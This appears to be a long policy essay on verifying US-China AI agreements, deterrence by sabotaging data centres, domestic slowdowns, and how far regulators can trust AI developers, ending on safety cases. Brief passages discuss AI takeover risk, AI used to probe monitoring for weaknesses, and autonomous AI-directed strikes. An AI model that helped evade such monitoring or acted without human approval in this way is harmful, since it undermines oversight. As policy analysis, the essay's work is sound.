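| A domestic slowdown | Nothing, as long as it stays behind | The size of its lead |

### A deal for states that expect cheating

Kokotajlo explained Plan A's four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. States should buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster. They should make AI research completely transparent, though customers' conversations with chatbots would stay private. They should let other companies and countries catch up. They should also keep the progress reversible, so that if the deal breaks down, everyone returns roughly to where they were before it.

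In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a contributor to the scenario explains that it assumes the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves naturally and obstructs American plans when it has reason to. China signs because it shares the worry about speed and because it is losing, so an enforced tie is attractive. Plan A therefore models China as self-interested and guards against an adversarial China, but takes a far-sighted American president for granted. A Chinese official deciding whether to sign would have no reason to assume the same about the president.

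Because neither state trusts the other, the deal has to benefit each even if the other cheats as much as it can. Auditors from both countries would first take control of the supply of new chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two states would then locate existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

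Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. Astral Codex Ten similarly estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

Money is therefore a minor obstacle, but the technology needs another year or two of development. David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better monitoring tools would let the data centres run again.

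### The chips nobody declares

Verification has to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners claim and find any that haven't been declared. In *AI 2040*, the world's AI chips at the start of 2029 are equivalent to about 200 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If investigators missed 1.5% of them, a cheat could have the equivalent of 3 million H100s. One branch of the scenario assumes a secret project with about 500,000. The AI Futures Project expects such projects to move slowly because they have so little computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that even a project with the full 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

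Export controls give some idea of how well states can track chips. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to show that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, for example through universities and resale in Southeast Asia. The 98.5% estimate could still hold, because Plan A would have Beijing's help in tracing chips, which export controls lack. But that help would be worth very little if the government were adversarial. Investigators would also rely on customer records to find chips outside the giant data centres, and those records are less useful once a chip has passed through several middlemen.

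A deal that its supporters call "trustless" still depends on honest inspectors, accurate declarations and untampered monitoring devices. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, adds that a cheat could set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. It suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work. That would be awkward to enforce, because people who want to strengthen the monitoring also have to study its weaknesses.

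### How much worse a late collapse would be

Plan A pauses progress in software from about 2030 but lets computing power keep growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed,

speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases since 2030)

Forethought takes the AI Futures Project's growth figures, which come to about two tenfold increases by 2033 and two more by 2040.

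| Year of collapse | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 times | About 15 days |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 625 times | About 14 hours |

These figures are rough. The growth rates that the AI Futures Project considers plausible after 2034 would make the 2040 speed-up between about 240 and 1,600 times. If each tenfold increase only tripled the speed, the speed-up would be 81 times.

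Unused algorithms would accumulate as well. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium of states would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could then use all the banned algorithms at once. Meanwhile, more and more companies and countries would acquire enough chips to start an intelligence explosion of their own. A patient adversary would therefore do best to keep the agreement for years before breaking it.

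Whether this makes Plan A a bad idea depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds and 95% if it collapses after the build-up. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 75% should sign if the chance of collapse is below about 78%, while someone who thinks it is 10% should sign only if that chance is below about 6%. So two governments could agree on how far to trust each other and still disagree about signing.

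### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The AI Futures Project's answer to this danger is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada and would depend on American messages in the same way. A state that caught the other cheating would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

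Any response to cheating would have to be quick. A three-day delay is less than 1% of a year-long intelligence explosion and a fifth of a 15-day one, while a 14-hour explosion would end well before the three days were up. Forethought warns that the cheating state could use any delay to copy its model's weights to a safe place or fly in troops to protect the data centres, and that it might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. One possible remedy is to keep each state's military out of the country that hosts its data centres.

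*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both are sovereign states with their own interests. It also argues that exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear deterrence relies on forces that survive a first strike, whereas the owner of a data centre that would not survive one has a reason to use it before losing it. A false alarm could be enough to start the destruction.

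A deal would require more trust if a third power, such as Europe, caught up in AI. Some of Europe's data centres would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could no longer stop a European breach alone, so it would have to trust China to help, even though China might be Europe's partner in the breach.

Forethought worries most that a state able to carry out the threat would decide not to. Fear of retaliation keeps the United States from launching a nuclear attack on Russia. By the same logic, if the United States cheated on a deal, China would not destroy American data centres, because the Americans would then destroy China's.

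The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, because a state that cheated could soon use them to rebuild its data centres. By then, they would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger resistance to bombing most of a country's industry.

China would have another reason to hesitate. In the scenario, by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. States also keep some chips in "cold storage", where the threat can't reach them, and the United States has 80% of these and China 8%. After mutual destruction, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

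A purely self-interested state might still carry out the threat if it feared AI enough. Leaving aside who wins the race, destruction is worthwhile when

reduction in the chance of doom > cost of the destruction / cost of doom

If losing the data centres and factories would be a tenth as bad as doom, destroying them is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of doom by more than ten percentage points. Leaders who think it would cut the risk from 50% to 20% would go ahead, but those who think the risk is only 5% to begin with would not, because it can't fall by ten points. Whether leaders would carry out the threat therefore depends more on what they believe about misalignment than on their goodwill, and that belief has to survive every change of government until 2040.

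Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb, without waiting for human approval, the data centres of any state that breaks the treaty. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy both economies before anyone checked it. Both states would also have to trust AI with the decision, which conflicts with the deal's purpose of avoiding trusting AI too early.

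### Holding back hardware instead

Forethought prefers the reverse plan, in which states would ban new data centres and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, the result would be much less explosive, because states would have fewer chips to race with.

The change has two main drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to align than smaller, more efficient ones whose reasoning consists of numbers that people can't interpret. Software also leaks, and a secret project can copy an algorithm much more easily than it can copy a data centre, which is one of the AI Futures Project's main reasons for preferring hardware. Forethought thinks better security would help, and so would algorithms that work well only at a very large scale.

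Forethought is unsure which version is safer, but argues for starting with software because that choice is easier to undo. A state can build more data centres if it discovers it needs more computing power, but if it discovers it can't verify the deal, it would have to demolish highly profitable ones.

The AI Futures Project has not dismissed this idea. Forethought says the project knew about the problem from feedback on a draft, and made the threat of destruction so central to the plan for that reason. In the discussion under the project's announcement of *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let software progress continue more slowly, which might gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that this was one of roughly five plans that can compete with the published one. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work that came out the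 day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

### Disagreements without cheating

States can also quarrel while both are obeying the rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by a critic of the AI Futures Project, argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it details how governments would see each other's computing power and how each could destroy the other's, but includes no procedures for making decisions.

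*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains how transparency is supposed to produce the rules. Each side would see all the other's AI research, object to anything it disliked and perhaps negotiate a ban. Roughly speaking, anyone in the world could see what any AI researcher sees and run any experiment they can run. That would make a dangerous project much harder to hide, but it would not settle what happens when China considers a technique dangerous and the United States, which profits from it, does not. The only sanction described in much detail is destroying most of the economy, which is far too severe for a dispute over a training method.

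Kokotajlo replies, in effect, that a treaty is the wrong model. He told 80,000 Hours that Plan A would look more like the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. The allies did not trust each other completely, and the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project throughout. Rivals can therefore work together closely without much good faith. But the allies had a common enemy that both could see, and their alliance broke down soon after that enemy was defeated.

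If China were cooperative, Plan A's inspections would be mostly unnecessary, and honest error by regulators would be the main danger. A self-interested China would comply as long as it expected to be caught and punished if it cheated, or feared AI itself, but it might also leave the deal. Astral Codex Ten cites two precedents: the START nuclear treaties, which lasted decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The United States abandoned the Iran deal while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, so the deal failed even though verification had worked.

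An adversarial China would hide chips, study the monitoring for weaknesses and wait. The worst mistake under Plan A would be to spend years building up computing power, believing that someone would destroy it if necessary. Forethought adds that if the deal broke down, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today, because the deal would have given it the latest algorithms and nearly as much computing power as the United States. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the chance of Chinese domination.

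### Stopping altogether

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop dangerous AI progress while letting people keep using current, safe AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of the agreement because the parties lack trust in each other. The AI Futures Project includes a halt of this kind in *AI 2040* as Plan S, and it said in a reply to commenters that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

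The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The cluster limit supports the training limit. If one H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the training limit, while a hidden cluster of 100,000 would take about seven hours.

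That hidden cluster would matter far more under a halt than under Plan A. Its 100,000 chips are negligible next to Plan A's 200 million legal ones, but under a halt, when nobody else is allowed to train large models, their owner would have the most advanced AI project in the world. A halt therefore requires better detection than Plan A does. However, a halt can tolerate a late collapse and Plan A can't, because Plan A would leave the parties with a large stock of new chips to race with.

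Research is harder to police than chips. One commenter on *AI 2040* argued that limits on data centres might not avert extinction, because researchers could find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, and wanted the United States and China to station officials permanently in each other's laboratories.

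Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any such algorithm, and that either could secretly run it. The agreement would hold only if each government was so afraid of misalignment that it refused to build superintelligence even though its rival might already be doing so. That is a much stronger conviction than a government needs to sign a deal it can verify. The AI Futures Project objected instead that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

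A halt agreed with a cooperative partner deprives the world of whatever benefits better AI would have brought, and this loss is greatest if alignment turns out to be easy. A self-interested partner complies where inspectors can see but is tempted to continue any research they can't. An adversarial partner can evade the halt with a single cluster that inspectors miss, and missing it is the most harmful error.

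### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that states will not keep promises about AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection.

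This threat is more credible than Plan A's in one respect. The saboteur acts before its rival has pulled ahead, and no agreement requires it to leave its own data centres vulnerable to the rival. The rival may retaliate, but a covert attack that delays a training run by a month is a much smaller step than destroying most of an economy, so a state is more likely to take it.

The strategy does not rely on good faith, but each state must know what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state can count its rival's chips and data centres without learning how close the rival is to superintelligence, and that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to notice. David Abecassis, who later worked on the draft agreement, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence requires a red line that rivals can recognise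 in time to act.

Suppose that 5% of large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of those but also raise the alarm over 10% of ordinary projects. For every 1,000 projects, there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If a state attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary projects. A stricter standard of proof would reduce that share, but more of the real bids would succeed.

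Sabotaging a cooperative state's project would turn a possible partner into an enemy. Deterrence works best on a self-interested state, which will hold back if it expects to lose an expensive data centre. An adversarial state can instead bury its data centres, spread training across many sites, or strike its rival first. The worst error for the two nuclear powers that lead in AI would be a major attack on a harmless project.

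Inspections would reduce false alarms, so even this strategy works better with some cooperation. The strategy can also serve as a fallback if talks fail, as in the AI Futures Project's course B.

### Slowing down inside the lead

The United States could also slow its own companies without any agreement, as long as it stays ahead. Amodei (2026) makes this the second of three steps in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, and the third is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment.

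Lifland reads the November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown is enough to make the risk very small, though he acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright. Amodei repeats in the essay that the United States should pursue coordination with China, alongside export controls. He also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would use his proposed pause to negotiate with China. If Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

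How much time a domestic slowdown can buy depends on what China does in the meantime. Amodei says, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Let L be the lead in months, and let u and v be the speeds of American and Chinese progress as fractions of their normal rates. If the United States is willing to use up its whole lead, and v is greater than u,

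extra time = L × (1 − u) / (v − u)

With a nine-month lead and American progress at half speed, the results are:

| Chinese progress, as a share of its normal speed | Extra time before China catches up |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 months |
| 75% | 18 months |
| 60% | 45 months |

If China doesn't slow down at all, the extra time the United States gains equals its lead, however gradually it uses up that lead. Even the year or two that Amodei hopes for will usually require either a longer lead than he describes or a slowdown by China as well. To gain five years, the United States would need China to slow to about 58% of its normal speed, nearly as large a slowdown as the American one. Lifland is therefore right that many years of delay would require something close to international coordination.

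China's AI progress might slow even without a deal. Kokotajlo thinks it depends largely on American progress, so it would slow if American progress did. Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which export controls protect. Mowshowitz, who rejects much of Amodei's essay, agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

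The measures under discussion would use only part of the lead. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland's group estimates that if this rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The group estimates a delay of three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A six-month lead could cover either delay, but both are far shorter than the one or two years in Amodei's September essay.

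Despite their rhetoric, both sides want new domestic rules, and neither relies on China's goodwill. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. IFP, a think tank, recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, so that a later deal remains possible. They disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. A domestic slowdown could work even against an adversarial China if careful companies can solve alignment in a year. If it takes ten years, the slowdown would fail even if China were merely self-interested, because China would catch up long before the work was done.

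A cooperative China would probably match an American slowdown, so never asking it to would be a serious mistake. A self-interested China would continue if it expected to gain from catching up, but might slow down if American caution convinced it that the danger was real. An adversarial China would use the time to catch up and would try to steal the leading models. Amodei thinks the worst outcome is that such a state develops powerful AI first. Lifland is more afraid that the United States will use up its whole lead and then conclude that it has to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe.

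## Rules for developers, from self-reporting to licensing

A domestic slowdown could succeed without China's help, but only if American companies obeyed rules about work that outsiders rarely see. Governments can choose among several kinds of rules, which differ in how much they rely on companies to tell the truth.

### A scale of trust

The table starts with the most trusting rule and ends with the least. The deceptive developer is an adversarial one that pretends to comply.

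| Rule | Cooperative developer | Self-interested developer | Deceptive developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Keeps it even when rivals don't | Keeps it while that is cheap or good publicity | Signs it to put off stricter rules |
| Required disclosure | Reports embarrassing results too | Promises little, and reports what an investigator could find anyway | Files false or selective reports |
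| Outside testing | Hands over its strongest model and helps the testers | Prepares the model for the known tests and prefers a lenient tester | Submits a cleaned-up version |
| Evaluators with staff-like access | Takes its worries to them | Behaves well wherever they can look | Moves the dangerous project to a team they haven't heard of |
| Licensing | Waits for approval and reports later problems | Meets the exact terms and lobbies for easier ones | Lies to get the licence, or uses the model internally without one |
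| Outright ban | Stops, even if it could have continued safely | Stops if it expects to be caught, and otherwise moves abroad | Continues in secret |

Stricter rules change the behavior of self-interested developers the most. Cooperative developers would have behaved well anyway, so the rules mainly add cost and delay for them. Deceptive developers stay dishonest, but they need many more accomplices to hide a project from resident evaluators than to write a false report.

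Each step down the table also requires more trust in people other than the developer. Licensing, unlike a pledge, needs a regulator, and it depends on how well officials decide who gets a licence.

### How large a penalty has to be

A self-interested developer obeys a rule when cheating would cost it more than it gained, on average:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by skipping a required test and has a 10% chance of getting caught. The penalty has to exceed $1 billion to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. If the regulator also confiscates the gain, the penalty only has to exceed $900 million.

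| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $100 million gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion |
| 10% | $1 billion |
| 50% | $200 million |
| 90% | $111 million |

Evaluators who raise the chance of detection from 10% to 50% therefore deter violations as much as a fivefold increase in the fine would. But if a deceptive company hides its violations well enough to cut the chance from 10% to 1%, the penalty needed to deter it rises to $10 billion, which may be more than the company could pay.

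Fines also fail to deter a company that expects to control the world's most powerful technology before its case reaches court, or one that doesn't know it is breaking the rule. A regulator with the power to block a model can solve the first problem if it acts in time, because blocking the model takes away what the company would gain by breaking the rule.

### Where actual rules fall

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Each company writes its own plan but can be fined for breaking it, which gives a self-interested company a reason to promise little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection were 10%, that fine would deter a single violation only if the company stood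 to gain less than $100,000 from it, so the law depends heavily on whistleblowers and fear of scandal.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants officials to be able to investigate serious incidents as well as receive reports of them, which would make a false report riskier.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between disclosure and outside testing. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties it explains come from the EU's AI Act, which also binds companies that don't sign. Signatories that make the most capable models agree to send safety reports to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with turnover above about $33 billion, the maximum fine would exceed the $1 billion needed in the example.

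In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed going further than disclosure. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

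Amodei had previously supported only transparency laws, including SB 53, because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take. He says he learned from Anthropic's own safety policy how badly a fixed list of requirements can age. He considers it very likely that 95% of the effort ends up going to requirements that hardly matter, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. This argument is about competence, so it would apply even if every developer were honest.

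His November proposals would reach further inside the company. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally
- mandatory testing, with government power to block internal training and use as well as commercial release
- resident evaluators with "roughly employee-like access"
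- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

The rules on internal use would close the loophole that OpenBrain uses to avoid British testing in *AI 2027*. Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because, even if most companies are careful, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. If five developers are each independently 90% likely to behave well, the chance that all five do is 59%.

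The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The magazine *Reason* objected in a November headline that the ban "would criminalize today's AI". Under a ban, officials would not have to judge whether a company's safety work is good enough, but they would still have to find anyone who kept building the banned systems.

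### Persuasion first

A regulator rarely knows whether a company is acting in good faith. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only when a firm fails to cooperate, first with warnings, then civil penalties, criminal prosecution and finally loss of the firm's licence. The regulator eases off once the firm reforms.

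Escalating penalties suit all three types of firm that Kagan and Scholz described. Even the amoral calculator complies early, because it can foresee that harsher penalties will follow if it doesn't, and the incompetent firm loses its licence only if it can't learn.

Starting with light rules also protects goodwill. The economist Bruno Frey answered Hume's maxim in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) by arguing that laws written for knaves can make decent people less willing to do the right thing unprompted. He pointed to Switzerland, where people evaded less tax in cantons that gave them a more direct say over public decisions. That is a correlation, and it concerns taxpayers rather than companies. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar by experiment in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their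 children late, roughly twice as many came late, and the number stayed high after the fines ended.

The small size of those fines matters. In a made-up example, 60% of firms obey a rule out of goodwill and 40% ignore it. A new penalty offends half of the willing firms. That leaves 30% that still obey out of goodwill and 70% that obey only if the penalty is large enough to deter them.

| Share of calculating firms that the penalty deters | Firms that comply |
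|---|---|
| 10% | 37% |
| 43% | 60% |
| 80% | 86% |

Penalties reduce goodwill, so a weak one does more harm than having none, although a strong one more than makes up for the loss. The risk of crowding out goodwill is therefore a better argument against token fines than against strict rules.

Gradual escalation has its own weakness with AI, because it depends on the regulator getting a second chance. A company can do better after filing an incident report late, but it can't take back a dangerous open-weight model once it has published the files for anyone to copy. A deceptive company may also avoid triggering escalation by looking cooperative. Amodei's proposals escalate too, but in response to the technology's danger. He expects that the most powerful systems may one day need rules closer to those for nuclear materials, however well their makers have behaved. This approach lets a regulator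 act before anyone has broken a rule, but it doesn't reward good conduct.

### How a voluntary framework became a licence

In June 2026, the US government went from voluntary review to something close to licensing in less than a month, without a new law. Adam Conner described the sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) and again in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026).

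In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that officials began to treat frontier AI as a security problem. President Trump declined to sign a first draft of an executive order on AI testing because he found it too regulatory. The version he signed on 2 June was almost the same, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, but it shortened the voluntary review before a model's release from 90 days to 30.

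Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that, under the order, national security agencies would build a classified test of hacking ability. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was covered. A clause added that nothing in the order authorised "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without a statute authorising it. Even so, NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* noted that a mandatory system would need this kind of government test for dangerous models.

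Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic had to take both models off the market and could not restore them until 1 July.

The legal basis was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether Commerce could treat a foreigner's access to a model as an export of its outputs. Those outputs don't exist until someone asks for them, and the department has said that potential access doesn't count as an export. Listing the models as controlled items would also have been hard, because the administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

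OpenAI was next, launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

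Licensing means requiring developers to get permission and penalising those who go ahead without it. The order had established the review, the action against Anthropic added the penalty, and GPT-5.6 became the first model to wait for permission. The deterrence condition explains why OpenAI might agree to a request it disliked. If a company saw a 20% chance that refusing would lead to a withdrawal costing $1 billion, the expected cost would be $200 million, probably more than it would lose in a two-week delay. OpenAI's compliance is therefore poor evidence of good faith.

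Officials' good faith is also in dispute. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a supply-chain risk, so the withdrawal could have been a reprisal. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, however, Lee (2026) took OpenAI's delay as a sign that the administration had a policy for the whole industry. Conner, who distrusts the administration, accepts that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

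Conner objects mainly to the secrecy. The administration finished the framework in early August but had still not published it in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could read it. He warns that a president could use such a system to give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials who can hold up a company's revenue will use that power to extract concessions, including over what models may output.

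Unpublished rules are also poor deterrents. The calculating actor in Ayres and Braithwaite's model complies early because it knows which conduct will bring which penalty. A company that can only guess what officials want has reason to spend money on their goodwill instead of on safety. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some in the industry were yearning for Biden-style regulation. Self-interest can thus lead a company to ask for rules if the alternative is an official's discretion.

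The White House then publicly returned to the most trusting option. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

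### Who benefits from the rules

Some critics distrust companies most when they ask for regulation. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a problem now called regulatory capture. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. A limit on the pace of progress could also help whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

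Karpf (2026) made the second point about Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but doubted that the industry should police itself. On the right, The Patriot Post asked who would benefit most from the November proposals in *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), and Terry (2026) reported their chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

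In his September essay, Amodei says Anthropic has put up with accusations of regulatory capture for years for supporting regulation. In November he added that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His June proposals also partly address the charge. The testing rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most small companies, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. However, the rival an incumbent has most reason to fear is a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier, and the threshold doesn't help such a company.

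In October, Politico gave the critics better evidence by publishing a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

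Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found further problems with the bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, so a lawyer he quotes expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would weigh the harm to the developer. The bill would also override SB 53 and similar state laws, even though Anthropic had asked Congress in June not to do that without a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*).

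Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June proposals into legal language and left out some of what the company wanted. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He also promised to revise the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded. He argued that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should stop a suspect model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

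Hashim saw business interests winning out over safety, but also a company protecting itself from a capricious government that had already targeted it. Both a sincere company and one that simply wanted to keep selling its product might want a court to check such officials.

The November essay was closer to what the critics had asked for. Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Observers who trust Anthropic can read this as the company's real view, without the compromises of a draft meant for Congress, while those who don't can read it as damage control. The favourable responses of Altman and Elon Musk to the September essay could likewise mean that rivals want a neutral party to enforce the rules or that incumbents are uniting to protect their position.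 In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha wrote "I don't buy it" about the theory that market position motivated an earlier Amodei essay.

The individual provisions a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its support for regulation in general. A company that wanted protection from rivals and lawsuits would ask Congress to override state laws, limit liability and let it choose its own evaluators. It would have little reason to ask for resident inspectors or for official power over its internal training. By that test, the October draft's provisions on state laws and evaluators suggest self-interest. Its approach to liability does not, because Cimino says the draft would leave companies liable. The November principles suggest good faith.

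However, a public essay costs its author little if the law is unlikely to pass, and one policy scholar told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed. If a law would cost a company $2 billion, and the company's support raised the chance of passage by one percentage point, the expected cost of that support would be only $20 million. The company's lobbying when a bill was close to passing would be much stronger evidence, because its support could then determine whether it had to pay the full $2 billion.

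## What a safety case takes on trust

A regulator that can block a model still has to judge whether the model is safe, and most of what the regulator knows will come from the company that built it. The company can set out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

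Two papers applied safety cases to frontier AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Each needs more trust in AI than the one before. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves and how governments could use them to regulate companies.

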